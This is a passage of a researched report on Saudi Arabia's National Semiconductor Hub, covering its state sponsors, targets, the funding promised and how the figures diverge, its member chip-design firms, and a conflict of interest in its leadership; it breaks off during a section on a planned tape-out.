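# Saudi Arabia's National Semiconductor Hub and the Kingdom's chip design plans

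## What the hub is and which state bodies stand behind it

The National Semiconductor Hub is a programme to attract chip design companies to Saudi Arabia and help new ones start there, with a target of at least 50 by 2030. It is part of Vision 2030, the government's plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. Saudi officials launched the hub in Riyadh on 5 June 2024 at the Future of Semiconductors Forum. King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST), a state research institution, runs the forum jointly with a research university, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST).

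Naveed Sherwani, an engineer and entrepreneur from Pakistan, has led the hub since the launch. He joined Intel in 1994 and later founded or co-founded several chip companies, according to ISES's *Naveed Sherwani, Ph.D*. When he took on the hub, he was chief executive of one of them, the US firm Rapid Silicon. Zawya credited him with the idea for the hub. In an interview for Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to lead the way forward with tech* (2024), he said he first understood the Kingdom's focus on technology at an Arab-China investment conference in June 2023, about a year before the launch, and decided the time was right for chips.

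### From specification to sale

The hub deals with only one part of the chip business. Suppose a company wants to sell a chip for electricity meters. It begins with a specification of what the chip must measure, how much power it may draw, what heat it must survive and what a meter maker would pay for it. Engineers then divide the chip into blocks, such as a processor, some memory and a radio. They rarely design every block from scratch. The company can license a ready-made processor or radio design, which the industry calls "IP" (intellectual property), and focus on what will set its chip apart.

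For the blocks they do design, the engineers write code that describes how the circuit should behave. Electronic design automation (EDA) software converts this code into a network of logic gates and then works out where each gate and wire will sit on the silicon. A handful of companies sell design firms licences for the main programs. Two of these vendors have taken part in the Saudi forums. Cadence sponsored the first, in March 2022, according to KAUST's *Future of Semiconductors Forum 2022, KACST, Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, and KAUST's *Future of Semiconductors Forum 2025* page lists a manager from Siemens EDA on the programme of the fourth.

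Verification comes next, though in practice it also runs alongside the design work. Engineers simulate the chip, check that signals arrive on time, and compare the layout with the rules of the factory that will make it. At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry produces masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and prints the layers one after another on wafers of very pure silicon. If the engineers find a serious mistake after that, the company usually has to pay for new masks and wait months for new wafers.

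A packaging contractor then cuts the wafers into individual chips, puts each one in a protective case with electrical contacts, and tests it. The design company has nothing to sell until this is done, and it still has to persuade a meter maker to build a product around the chip.

A company that works this way is called "fabless" because it has no fabrication plant, or fab. It specifies, designs, verifies and sells the chip, and pays other companies to make it. The model appeals mainly because it avoids the cost of a fab. A modern one costs billions of dollars. KAUST Innovation's *Semiconductor Industry Overview* (2023) explains that a fab needs expensive equipment, materials and labour, then constant upgrades as the technology advances. A fabless company spends its money on salaries, software licences, bought-in blocks and the bill for each tape-out. It pays most of this before its first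 sale, so a design start-up still needs patient investors, but a venture fund can cover sums of this size.

Design also accounts for 53% of the value added in integrated circuits, according to a 2021 estimate by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association that KAUST Innovation cites. But the figure covers the whole industry, and large established firms earn much of that value, so it is a poor guide to what a newcomer with a simple chip will earn. The white paper also counts flexibility as an advantage, because a fabless company can shift production between plants. However, engineers draw a layout to one foundry's rules, so moving to another foundry means redoing much of the physical design.

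Zawya's launch coverage quoted Sherwani as planning "50 fab semiconductor companies", but "fab" is almost certainly a slip for "fabless". Fab companies would have their own factories, whereas the same article opens by referring to 50 chip design companies, and Bloomberg, which also interviewed him at the forum, reported a plan for fabless firms.

### Who does what

The Research, Development and Innovation Authority (RDIA) announced the hub. The Council of Ministers created RDIA by a resolution of 1 June 2021, according to Saudipedia's *What Are the duties of the Research, Development, and Innovation Authority?* (2025). RDIA funds research, proposes policy and coordinates the country's research centres. It is administratively and financially autonomous and reports to the Prime Minister (Saudipedia, *Research, Development, and Innovation Authority*, 2025). The Prime Minister, Crown Prince Mohammed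 bin Salman, also chairs the supreme committee that decides long-term research strategy, according to the UK Science and Innovation Network's *SIN Country Summary Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

At the forum, Mohammed Al-Otaibi, RDIA's acting head, presented the hub's main features and said RDIA was creating "one national umbrella for the local semiconductor industry", according to Zawya. It is not clear how much the umbrella covers. At a forum in Riyadh in 2026, Sherwani, the head of the hub, gave a keynote titled "A Call for a Saudi Semiconductor Localization Plan 2030" and stressed the urgency of coordinated national frameworks, according to Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom accelerates semiconductor localization drive at high-level industry forum in Riyadh*. His call for a plan suggests that RDIA did not already have one in force.

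KACST, which hosted the launch, was founded in 1977. It conducts research in fields from energy to nanotechnology and also manages technology parks and incubators, according to the World Economic Forum's *King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST)*. In 2022, before the hub existed, it started a Saudi Semiconductors Program to build up local design skills, as Fast Company Middle East reported. At the opening session, KACST's president, Munir Eldesouki, announced several projects alongside the hub. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia sets up National Semiconductor Hub to attract SR1 billion investment* (2024) describes them in most detail. The projects included Ignition, an incubator for chip start-ups, and a master's programme with Princess Nourah Bint Abdulrahman University and the University of California, Los Angeles.

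The largest was the National Capability Center for Semiconductors, which combines the clean rooms of KACST and KAUST, for a total of more than 3,600 square metres of laboratory space. (A clean room has filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip.) Eldesouki promised that researchers from over 30 Saudi universities would have access. KAUST's *National Capability Center for Semiconductors (NCCS)* page likewise describes it as a way to give researchers access to equipment. The center is useful for training people and trying out new devices, but a fabless firm with a product to sell would still need a commercial foundry.

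KAUST, a research university at Thuwal, contributes its clean room and academics, and has helped run the forum since the first edition. It hosted the 2025 edition on its campus with KACST and the education and research foundation of NEOM, the planned city in the north-west. RDIA and the hub gave that event "strategic support", according to KAUST's *Saudi Future of Semiconductors Forum 2025* (2025).

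Part of the money for companies comes from the National Technology Development Program (NTDP), which started in 2020 with a budget of SR2.5 billion (about $667 million), according to Saudipedia's *National Technology Development Program* (2025). NTDP offers grants, wage subsidies, loan guarantees and help with relocation, which Saudi officials call support products. A foreign technology company that moves to the Kingdom can get up to $1.4 million, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *National Technology Development Program (NTDP)*. At the hub's launch, officials promised its companies more than SR150 million of this support. Ismail's *Cabinet approves extension of NTDP until 2030* (2026) reports that the cabinet has since extended NTDP to the end of 2030, so the program should run until the hub's target date.

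The Global Entrepreneurship Network knows of no comprehensive independent evaluation of NTDP. It also suspects that some of the companies that move may keep only a minimal presence, mainly to qualify for government contracts. This second concern is also relevant to the hub, because its headline target is a number of companies.

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund, was to invest in manufacturing through its electronics company, Alat. Ross Jatou, Alat's head of semiconductors, told the forum that "Alat will not be able to do this alone" and named the hub, KACST and KAUST as the institutions that would help (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia launches ‘National Semiconductor Hub’ to drive industry localization*, 2024). Alat has since dropped its plans to invest in chip production, according to unnamed sources (Martin, *Saudi’s $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip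 ambitions*, 2026).

### The ministry's part

None of the launch reports by Saudi Gazette, Arab News, Bloomberg and Zawya describes the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) as owning, funding or supervising the hub. The minister, Abdullah Alswaha, did attend the opening session, and he represents the Kingdom in talks with foreign chip companies. In October 2025 he met Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as part of an effort to localise semiconductor value chains, according to MCIT's *Minister of Communications Meets with Intel CEO to Strengthen Partnership in Semiconductors* (2025). That notice does not mention the hub, and neither do the ministry's official biographies of Alswaha and his deputy for technology.

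MCIT is formally linked to the hub's companies through NTDP. The ministry launched NTDP as one of its own programmes, according to Saudi Gazette's *NTDP to create 10,000 jobs by 2026* (2022), and the Global Entrepreneurship Network places it under the ministry's governance. Ibrahem AlNasser, the deputy minister for technology, chairs its executive committee, according to MCIT's *Deputy Minister for Technology* page. NTDP therefore answers to MCIT, and a hub company that receives an NTDP grant is supported by a ministry programme. This gives the ministry a say over one source of money but does not put it in charge of the hub.

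The other links are posts that Alswaha has held, and the sources disagree about them. At the launch, Saudi Gazette listed him as both minister and chairman of KACST's board, a post he had held since March 2021 according to Arab News' *Who's Who*. An older biography, KAUST's *H.E. Abdullah Alswaha*, and Saudipedia's *Abdullah al-Sawahah* (2025) also list him as chairman of RDIA. But MCIT's *Minister of Communications & Information Technology* page, as it stood in March 2026, lists him as chairman of the Saudi Space Agency, the NEO Space Group, the Digital Government Authority and the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, and as a board member of Alat and of Humain, PIF's artificial intelligence company. It does not list KACST or RDIA. He may have given up both chairs by then, or the ministry's list may be incomplete.

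The evidence that Alswaha chaired KACST in June 2024 is stronger than the evidence that he chaired RDIA. Two Saudipedia articles with the same date list different chairmen for RDIA's board. One lists Alswaha, while the article on the authority itself lists the Prime Minister. The board may have been confused with the supreme committee, which the Prime Minister certainly chairs. It is uncertain who chairs either KACST or RDIA now.

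Before he became KACST's full president, Eldesouki likewise held three posts at once, as assistant minister at MCIT, acting president of KACST and adviser to RDIA's chairman, and he led the team that set up RDIA, according to MCIT's *Assistant Minister at Ministry of Communications and Information Technology* page. A small group of people has moved between these institutions, which probably makes coordination easier. Formally, though, RDIA reports to the Prime Minister and not to the ministry, regardless of who chairs its board.

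The hub's own position is less clear. The launch reports, KAUST's forum pages and MCIT's biographies do not specify whether it is a company, a non-profit body or a unit of RDIA, or who appoints its head. Sherwani's title also varies between sources. He was chairman in the Arab News interview of August 2024 and in KAUST's programme for May 2025, and chief executive in Riyadh Daily's account of the 2026 forum, while ISES gives him both titles. The best-supported description, used in Middle East AI News' *Edge AI inferencing pioneer Kneron to open subsidiary in Riyadh*, is that RDIA launched the hub and that KACST and KAUST are its partners. This description does not establish to whom Sherwani reports.

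### Why simple chips, and why abroad

At the launch Sherwani set modest technical goals. "We're not trying to replace Nvidia or challenge Intel," he said, adding, "Once we have built a base, then we can talk." He told Bloomberg that the hub would concentrate on simple chips rather than the most advanced and politically sensitive ones, and that companies would have their chips manufactured abroad, at least in the medium term.

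This makes engineering sense. The industry sorts manufacturing technology into generations called process nodes, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes. On an older node, the masks cost less, a small team can manage the design, and more foundries compete for the order. A new company can also survive a failed tape-out on an older node, while a failure on the newest nodes might put it out of business. Many products, including cars, need only chips made on older nodes. Saudi Arabia aims to have 500,000 electric cars by 2030, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Launches $266 Mln Investment Fund for Semiconductor Development*. Sherwani has argued that a country that wants to make electric cars must also make semiconductors.

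Bloomberg also reported in the same article that US officials had told their Saudi counterparts to choose between Chinese and American technology as they built up a chip industry. Sherwani did not give this as his reason for avoiding advanced chips in the remarks Bloomberg printed, but a programme that avoids them gives US officials less to object to.

The choice fits less well with another of Sherwani's arguments, national sovereignty. He told Asharq Al-Awsat that the hub would serve the Kingdom's sovereignty needs, and in the Arab News interview he answered those who would rather import chips with "I think that dependence is not healthy". But a Saudi fabless firm would still depend on foreign foundries and, most likely, on foreign design software. Sherwani himself listed easy access to Taiwan and Korea, where the largest foundries are, as an advantage of the Kingdom's location. Saudi Arabia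 would own the designs and have engineers who know how to make more of them. Sherwani seems to put the engineers first. He told Arab News that the mission was "not to establish 50 companies" but to get Saudis into the industry, which he thinks foreigners cannot run for them.

Other Gulf states are also putting chip design and assembly ahead of fabrication, according to MEED's *Gulf chip ambitions focus on design over fabs* (2026), and the region's semiconductor projects are worth $833 million, about 0.05% of the $1.68 trillion global pipeline. In his keynote at the 2026 forum, Sherwani went further than he had in 2024, asking for advanced packaging and manufacturing partnerships in the Kingdom as well as design.

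## Official announcements: targets, money and incentives

At the launch in June 2024, Saudi officials gave the hub four targets for 2030: at least 50 chip design companies, 5,000 trained engineers, 25 leading experts from abroad, and SR50 billion (about $13 billion) of value. Arab News reported all four. Other outlets worded them differently, in some cases enough to change what would count as success.

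### The four targets

Arab News wrote that at least 50 companies would be established in the Kingdom. Mohammed Al-Otaibi, RDIA's acting head, promised only to "support" 50, according to Riyadh Daily's *KACST President Launches Ambitious Initiatives to Localize Electronic Chip Design*. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia launches SAR 1B fund to invest in semiconductor firms* (2024) described the aim as bringing the country's total to 50 semiconductor firms, including any already there. None of these versions sets a minimum number of staff, chips or sales, so a foreign company with three people in a Riyadh office might count. Fifty is still a lot. Malaysia has long assembled and tested chips, but it has only 20 to 30 chip design companies, according to remarks by its deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, reported by TechNode Global.

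Arab News reported a target of training 5,000 engineers, while Saudi Gazette and Riyadh Daily both wrote "train and employ". The second target is much harder to meet, because the hub can run courses but companies have to do the hiring. It is also unclear how many of the 5,000 must be Saudis. Makkah Newspaper's *Empowering Saudi Innovators Globally* (2024) specifies Saudi engineers, but Zawya counted the 5,000 among the talent that the hub wants to attract to the Kingdom. By February 2025, the hub also planned to train graduates from Egypt and Pakistan in an eight-month course, according to techovedas' *50 Chip Firms by 2030*.

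KACST separately promised at the launch to train 500 researchers and students a year through the shared clean rooms. That would be about 3,000 people in six years. However, clean-room work mostly teaches people to make and test devices, while a fabless firm mainly needs people who can design and verify circuits.

The 25 experts would come on premium residency, a permit that lets foreigners live in the Kingdom without a Saudi sponsor. Saudi Gazette said they would provide "vision, advice and guidance", so they would be advisers more than staff. Recruiting them is probably the easiest target to meet, since the government issues the permits itself.

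The SR50 billion figure is the vaguest. Zawya quoted Sherwani as wanting to "create a value of SAR50 billion in five to six years", which could mean the companies' total worth. Arab News and Leap Forward's *Saudi Arabia Launches National Semiconductor Hub With US$266 Million Fund* applied the figure to the Kingdom's whole chip design "ecosystem". If it means company value, the 50 firms would have to be worth an average of SR1 billion each. If it means yearly sales, they would need about 1.3% of the $1 trillion world market that Al-Otaibi expects within a few years. The accounts of Al-Otaibi's own announcement in Saudi Gazette, Riyadh Daily and Makkah Newspaper omit the figure, so it may be Sherwani's ambition rather than a target that RDIA adopted.

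### The ten incentives

Sherwani told Bloomberg that the hub would offer ten incentives to anyone who starts a chip company in the Kingdom. None of the launch coverage lists all ten, and EnterpriseAM's *Gov’t sets up SAR 1 bn deep tech VC fund* called them "as-yet unspecified". Between them, Bloomberg and Zawya mention five: workspace, relocation help, a salary subsidy, premium residency and access to the fund. Support from NTDP may be a sixth, though it may overlap with the salary subsidy and relocation help, which NTDP already offers.

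The salary subsidy is the most concrete of the incentives. It can cover half the salaries of a company's Saudi hires for two years. A hypothetical company with 20 Saudi engineers, each earning SR20,000 a month, would owe SR9.6 million in salaries over that period (20 × SR20,000 × 24), and the subsidy would cover SR4.8 million (about $1.3 million). The company would have to pay full salaries from the third year, when it may have only just begun to sell its first chip.

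This is generous for one small firm but would be expensive at the scale of the targets. If all 5,000 engineers were Saudis on the same hypothetical salary, half their pay for two years would come to SR1.2 billion, which is more than the SR1 billion announced for the whole fund and eight times the NTDP support.

The NTDP money is less certain than most headlines suggested. Al-Otaibi said NTDP "will provide" the SR150 million (about $40 million), but Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the hub "aims to secure" the sum, which would mean NTDP had not yet committed it. Split evenly among 50 firms, it comes to SR3 million ($800,000) each. If each firm instead got NTDP's maximum relocation support of $1.4 million, the money would run out after 28 firms.

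By February 2025 the offer had apparently grown. Each company would receive around $2 million in operational and working capital support, according to techovedas, which covered Sherwani's remarks at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. A Middle East AI News headline, *Kneron lands $2 million grant for Saudi expansion*, about a US chip company that joined the programme, lends the figure some support. But $2 million for each of 50 firms is $100 million, two and a half times what NTDP was to provide, and techovedas does not specify who would pay or whether the sum includes the salary subsidy.

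### The fund

The hub's venture capital fund has changed size at least twice. Such a fund pools investors' money and buys shares in young companies, rather than giving them grants, in the hope that a few will grow enough to cover the losses on the rest.

On the day of the launch, reports already differed on whether the fund existed. Asharq Al-Awsat wrote that Saudi Arabia had launched a fund of SR1 billion. Arab News said the fund exceeded that sum, and Argaam put it at "up to" SR1 billion. But in Riyadh Daily's account of Al-Otaibi's speech, the hub "aims to attract" over SR1 billion of investment capital by 2030. Makkah Newspaper gave the same version after the forum closed. The trade site Evertiq, in *Saudi Arabia sets up National Semiconductor Hub*, also described the sum as a target.

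They also disagreed about whose money it was. Bloomberg reported that the fund would have 1 billion riyals "in Saudi money". Sherwani told Zawya that a consortium of deep tech venture capitalists had created it and that it was "starting with SAR1 billion". Gad (2024) named the hub as the fund's manager in *Saudi Arabia unveils new fund to bolster semiconductor industry*. These accounts are consistent if Saudi venture capital firms were to provide the money and the hub was to run the fund. Al-Otaibi was the senior official and his version is the most cautious, so the safest reading is that the 1 billion riyals had yet to be raised in June 2024.

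Eight months later, at LEAP, the plan was much bigger. According to techovedas, a new National Semiconductor Fund would form part of a $3.2 billion investment plan, with $800 million of public money and $2.4 billion from private investors. The first round would be $500 million, with $50 million from the hub and $450 million from private investors. Twenty-four local venture capitalists backed the fund, and the hub was also seeking foreign investors.

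The evidence for these figures is thin. techovedas quotes Sherwani on other matters but cites no document for the fund. *Leap 2025* (Cabral, 2025), The National's report on Sherwani's speech at the conference, repeats the goal of 50 firms but gives no figures for a fund. ventureLAB's *Dispatches from the Frontlines*, a Canadian visitor's notes from LEAP, also confirms the 50-firm goal. The $3.2 billion is best treated as an intention that Sherwani probably described at LEAP, not as committed money.

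At the Future of Semiconductors Forum in May 2025, RDIA and the hub announced a $500 million venture capital fund for early-stage and growing fabless firms, with Apex FundRock as manager, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Saudi Arabia advances chip design with 25 prototypes developed by KACST*. This is probably the first round from February, since the amount is the same. If so, the hub would still contribute only a tenth of it. Fast Company Middle East describes the fund as building on the one from 2024, but it is unclear whether the new fund replaced the SR1 billion or added to it.

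Other records of the forum do not confirm the announcement. KAUST's programme has no item on a fund, and Riyadh Daily's *KAUST Hosts Future of Semiconductors Forum 2025* does not mention one. This is only weak evidence against the announcement, because Al-Otaibi and Sherwani both spoke on the first morning and either could have announced the fund then.

There is no public report that the fund has closed (that its investors have signed binding commitments) or bought shares in any company. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that speakers at the 2026 forum in Riyadh discussed how to activate "financing and investment frameworks". Its report contains no figure for a fund, although a working $500 million fund would have been an obvious thing to mention.

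The Saudi chip investments on record came from investors other than the hub's fund. Gad (2026) reported in *Rimal Semiconductors secures strategic investment from Keheilan Deep Tech Fund* that Rimal, a Saudi company that designs power chips, took money in March 2026 from a fund run by Keheilan Asset Management, a private firm that was planning another fund of just $8 million. The US company MemryX joined the hub's programme in May 2025, but its Saudi partner was the investment arm of NEOM, according to Middle East AI News' *NEOM backs MemryX to scale Edge computing AI chips*. Wa'ed Ventures, the venture arm of the state oil company Aramco, is also a $500 million fund and is easy to confuse with the hub's. It has invested in Rebellions, a South Korean chip company.

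The plan's public funding may now be harder to obtain. In 2026 the government reviewed its spending and cancelled some of its most ambitious projects, according to Martin. Martin does not connect the review to the hub, but such a review could delay a commitment of $800 million.

### What the money would buy

A rough test of the plan is to divide each announced sum by 50 firms.

| Money announced | Total | Equal share per firm |
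|---|---|---|
| NTDP support, June 2024 | SR150 million ($40 million) | $0.8 million |
| Venture fund, June 2024 | SR1 billion ($267 million) | $5.3 million |
| Venture fund, May 2025 | $500 million | $10 million |
| Whole investment plan, February 2025 | $3.2 billion | $64 million |

A venture fund would turn some firms down and invest several times the average in others, and firms that move from abroad may already have investors. The averages are therefore useful mainly for checking whether the targets are consistent with each other.

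The original targets fit badly with the SR1 billion fund. Spreading 5,000 engineers across 50 firms means 100 per firm. At the invented salary of SR20,000 a month, they would cost each firm SR24 million a year, but a firm's average share of the fund is only SR20 million. That would pay the engineers for ten months, or 20 with the salary subsidy, and leave nothing for design software, licensed blocks or masks. To keep 100 engineers, a firm would need large sales or much more private investment. Firms of about 20 people are more realistic for a fund of this size, but 50 of them would employ only about 1,000 engineers.

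The cost of designing a chip depends mainly on its complexity and process node. Sim, the Malaysian deputy minister, said that bringing a chip from concept to prototype can cost up to $100 million. At that price, the SR1 billion would pay for two chips, with some money left over. But $100 million is an upper limit, and Sim had a reason to quote a high number because he was explaining why start-ups need state help. TechNode Global's report does not give the cost of a simple chip on an older node. Malaysia itself plans to spend only about $4.3 million a year on its programme for chip design companies, less than one Saudi firm's share of the SR1 billion. It hopes to save money by having companies share design software and laboratories. That would also suit the Saudi hub, since its firms would be small and need the same software.

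Recent funding rounds are another guide to costs. MemryX, which makes low-power AI chips for cameras and industrial systems, raised $44 million to expand production and develop its next chip. Rebellions raised $124 million, partly to speed up work on a chip for large language models, according to EnterpriseAM. Even TYLsemi, a start-up that aims to make custom chips affordable for small companies, began with $43 million, eight times the average share of the SR1 billion (Shilov, 2026, *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding*). These rounds also pay for production, software and sales, so they overstate the cost of design alone, but a company needs all three before it can earn money from a chip.

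SR20 million could plausibly pay for the kind of chip Sherwani described at the launch. Suppose the invented company with 20 engineers takes two years to design a controller for electricity meters on an older node. After the subsidy, it spends SR4.8 million on salaries, which leaves about SR15 million ($4 million) for software, licensed blocks, masks, packaging and testing. It would have to license most of the blocks, and it might not survive more than one failed tape-out. It could not afford to develop an AI processor on a recent node without other investors. The $2 million reported in February 2025 would not be enough to bring even the meter chip to market. It would cover the 20 engineers' full salaries for about a year and a half, so it makes more sense as help with opening an office.

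At $64 million per firm, the hub could afford much more ambitious chips, but three quarters of that money would have to come from private investors whom no one has named. The 2024 figures still circulate as if they were current. Middle East AI News' *Saudi chip design startup Rimal raises bridge round* lists the SR1 billion fund, the SR150 million from NTDP and the 5,000 engineers as the backing for the hub, although the fund had changed by then. All these figures come from the same two-day forum, so repeating them adds no evidence. The announcements show what officials promised and by when, but confirming that the money exists would require a closing notice from Apex FundRock, accounts from NTDP, or a company that names the fund as a shareholder.

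## The record so far: firms, chips and engineers

By early December 2026, public announcements had linked seven named chip companies to the hub, against a target of 50 by 2030. At least five of the seven are foreign. No official list of members could be found, so the real number may be higher, though some of the seven have announced only a plan to open an office. Two more chip companies have set up in Riyadh with no known link to the hub, which makes nine in all.

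| Company | Home | What it designs | Link to the hub | Best public evidence of activity in the Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemryX | Michigan | AI chips for cameras and sensors | Member since May 2025 | Managers assigned to Riyadh, Saudi sales partner, planned use by NEOM |
| EdgeCortix | Japan | Low-power AI chips | Selected for first cohort | Saudi sales partner |
| Kneron | San Diego | AI chips for vehicles and security devices | Partner | $2 million state grant |
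| Movandi | Irvine, California | Wireless chips | Partner since December 2025 | Selection for state relocation support |
| UltraSense | California | Chips for touch-free controls | Joint centre announced | Took part in February 2026 forum |
| Intelligent Machines | Unclear | AI chips | Reported member | None beyond the announcement |
| Epic Semi | Saudi Arabia | AI and connectivity chips | Shares its chief executive | Product launch in Riyadh |
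| Rimal Semiconductors | Riyadh | Power chips | None known | Saudi investors |
| Rebellions | South Korea | AI chips for data centres | None known | Riyadh subsidiary, work with Aramco |

### The first cohort

According to techovedas, Sherwani said that 64 US fabless firms applied for the first cohort and that the hub accepted 16, though it had aimed for five. The site attributes the figures to his appearance at LEAP in February 2025 but links to no recording or document, and the original source remains untraced. An EdgeCortix press release in Semiconductor Digest instead gives "nearly 70 global applicants". Both numbers could be right if a few non-American firms also applied. However, EdgeCortix presumably got its number from the hub, so it is not independent confirmation.

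At the same conference, Cabral reported, Sherwani said that ten companies, "mostly based in Silicon Valley", would start work in Riyadh within two to three months, or by about mid-May 2025. He may have expected the other six later. Cabral's report does not name any of the ten, and they are hard to match with the companies that have since come forward, because MemryX is from Michigan, EdgeCortix is Japanese, and Kneron and Movandi are from southern California. Most of the Silicon Valley firms are therefore still unidentified, and they may not have come.

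### Branches of foreign firms

MemryX has the best-documented presence of the hub's foreign members. Its MX3 chip runs AI models near the camera or sensor that collects the data, an approach known as "edge AI", so video does not have to be sent to a distant data centre. MemryX says the chip uses less than a tenth of the power of a graphics processor for this work. When the company joined the hub in May 2025, it was recruiting chip designers, software developers and customer support staff in Riyadh, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *MemryX enters strategic partnership with National Semiconductor Hub of Saudi Arabia*.

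That September, MemryX (2025) announced that its Riyadh office would open in October under a general manager and a vice president based there. Its board was to meet in the city the same week, according to Middle East AI News' *Chipmaker MemryX to open Riyadh office* (2025). No report of the opening itself has been found, but in July 2026 Ebttikar and MemryX (2026) announced that Ebttikar, a Saudi company that assembles computer systems for government and business clients, would prefer MemryX chips for suitable computer vision projects. The agreement gives MemryX a way to reach customers, but the announcement does not name any.

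The MX3 is also an existing product, and MemryX was raising money to expand its production before joining the hub. Sales to Saudi customers would therefore be weak evidence that the Kingdom can design chips. The next generation, the MX4, would be better evidence if engineers in Riyadh did a substantial part of the work. MemryX has not published how many engineers it employs there.

MemryX appointed Ross Jatou as chief executive in June 2026 (MemryX, 2026). Jatou had led semiconductors at Alat, so he knows the Saudi state's chip plans firsthand.

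EdgeCortix sells a similar kind of chip, the SAKURA-II. In the release that Semiconductor Digest published, the company said the Saudi Ministry of Investment had selected it for the hub's programme and that it would receive grants to set up a subsidiary. The Riyadh office was due to open in the first quarter of 2025 and to handle engineering and product development as well as sales. There is no public confirmation that it opened. In July 2025, EdgeCortix (2025) named Ebttikar as its sales partner for the Middle East and North Africa. A year later Ebttikar gave MemryX preferred status, so two of the hub's recruits may be competing for the same Saudi customers through the same Saudi company.

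The firmest evidence on Kneron is a $2 million grant from NTDP, the state technology programme, which took no shares in return, according to Waya Media's *US-based Kneron Secures USD 2M Grant from Saudi Arabia’s NTDP*. The grant came through Relocate, an NTDP scheme for foreign companies, which suggests that the $2 million per company that techovedas reported was at least partly NTDP money. The grant also exceeds the $1.4 million maximum that the Global Entrepreneurship Network gives for relocation support. Kneron planned to use the money for a Riyadh centre to develop and sell AI chips, but no report of its opening has come to light.

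In December 2025, Movandi (2025) announced that it had been selected for Relocate. It designs radio chips for 5G networks and satellite links, and is one of the few recruits outside AI. It was still planning its Riyadh office at the time, according to a copy of the full release in *تدشين برنامج اشباه الموصلات السعودي*, a thread on an Arabic defence forum. The thread also contains an announcement that Intelligent Machines, a developer of AI chips, had joined the hub. A forum post is weak evidence, so the company or the hub needs to confirm its membership.

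Sherwani said at LEAP that the hub and UltraSense were working with the Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources to set up a design and manufacturing centre in Riyadh for chips that let people control devices without touching them. Riyadh Daily listed UltraSense among the participants in a semiconductor forum a year later but did not mention the centre.

Rebellions, a South Korean company backed by Aramco's venture arm, has set up a subsidiary in Riyadh to support its work with Aramco and supply chips for the oil company's AI data centres, according to The Startup Scene's *Korean AI Chipmaker Rebellions Opens Its First Saudi Entity in Riyadh*. MemryX is the closest equivalent among the hub's foreign members. NEOM's investment fund backs it, and NEOM plans to use its chips in the new city's infrastructure, according to Middle East AI News. The $15 million Rebellions received from its prospective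 customer's venture arm probably did more to bring it to Riyadh than a relocation grant would have.

### Companies founded in the Kingdom

Houssam Salem founded Rimal Semiconductors in Riyadh in 2025. It designs power chips, which switch and convert electricity in equipment such as electric cars and solar installations. These are close to the simple, useful products that Sherwani described at the hub's launch. Foundries in Taiwan, South Korea and China make the chips. Middle East AI News reported that Rimal had six contracts "in the pipeline", including one with a large Egyptian conglomerate, but did not identify a chip that Rimal had delivered.

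Epic Semi has a broader and much more ambitious range. At a launch event in Riyadh, it presented product lines for edge AI, robotics, connected devices and cloud computing, according to Ismail (2025), in *Epic Semi introduces Saudi-made chips to power AI and cloud technology*. They included a processor for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a processor is far more complex than the simple chips in the hub's original plan. Epic Semi also presented a liquid cooling system, which is not a chip, and solid-state drives, which are storage devices that a company can assemble from memory and controllers it buys from others.

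The headline of Ismail's article describes the products as "Saudi-made", although Epic Semi has no fab. The article does not name a foundry, a customer or a delivery date. Eye of Riyadh's *Belgian AI Infrastructure Technologies Set for Localization in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Epic Semi and the Belgian company Tonomia announced a "strategic intent to collaborate" on bringing Tonomia's modular AI data centres to the Kingdom.

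Both Rimal and Epic Semi call themselves Saudi Arabia's first fabless chip company. ISES's company profile, *EPIC Semi*, repeats Epic's claim but gives no founding date, so it does not show which company was first.

The Saudi Electronic Materials Company designs and manufactures its products, which include motion sensors and heat-sensing camera chips. ISES's *Transforming Challenges into Opportunities* (2025) describes a talk by Abdullah Alshehri on how the company built what it calls the first Saudi fab. Because the company does its own manufacturing, it does not belong in a count of fabless firms. It has no known link to the hub, but it shows that some chip-making skills exist elsewhere in the Kingdom.

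More start-ups may come through a competition run by LAB7, an Aramco programme, in partnership with the hub and others. Applications closed in March 2026 and the organisers were to announce the winners in July, according to the World Economic Forum's *Powering the Future of Industrial AI & Semiconductors*. That page does not name any winners.

### Sherwani's two jobs

Naveed Sherwani runs both the hub and Epic Semi. Ismail's article of 2 November 2025 quotes him as Epic's chief executive. Six weeks later, Movandi's announcement quotes him as the hub's chief executive, welcoming the company to the Kingdom.

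The overlap creates an obvious conflict of interest. The hub helps choose which companies receive public support, and it was to put $50 million into a venture fund for chip firms. Epic Semi sells edge AI chips, as do MemryX, EdgeCortix and Kneron. A company that applies to the hub might have to share its product plans and finances with an organisation whose head runs a competitor. The hub also wants to place newly trained engineers with its companies, and Epic Semi needs engineers too.

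One argument for the arrangement is that Saudi Arabia has very few people who have founded a chip company, and Sherwani has founded several. A working Saudi firm might also persuade others to follow. There is no public evidence that the hub has given Epic Semi money or favoured it over other applicants. The usual safeguards would be an independent selection committee and a rule that Sherwani takes no part in decisions that affect Epic Semi or its competitors, but no published account of such safeguards has come to light. Ismail reports only that Epic Semi "plans to work with" the hub.

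### A tape-out, payment cards and 25 prototypes

At LEAP in February 2025, Sherwani set two dated targets. The first was for a tape-out. "By July 2025, we hope to tape out our first chip from Saudi Arabia," he said, according to techovedas. No confirmation has come to light that this happened, on time or later. It may have happened without an announcement, since young companies often keep quiet about a tape-out until they have tested the chips from the foundry. But Sherwani had announced the date publicly, and the hub would have had good reason to publicise a success.

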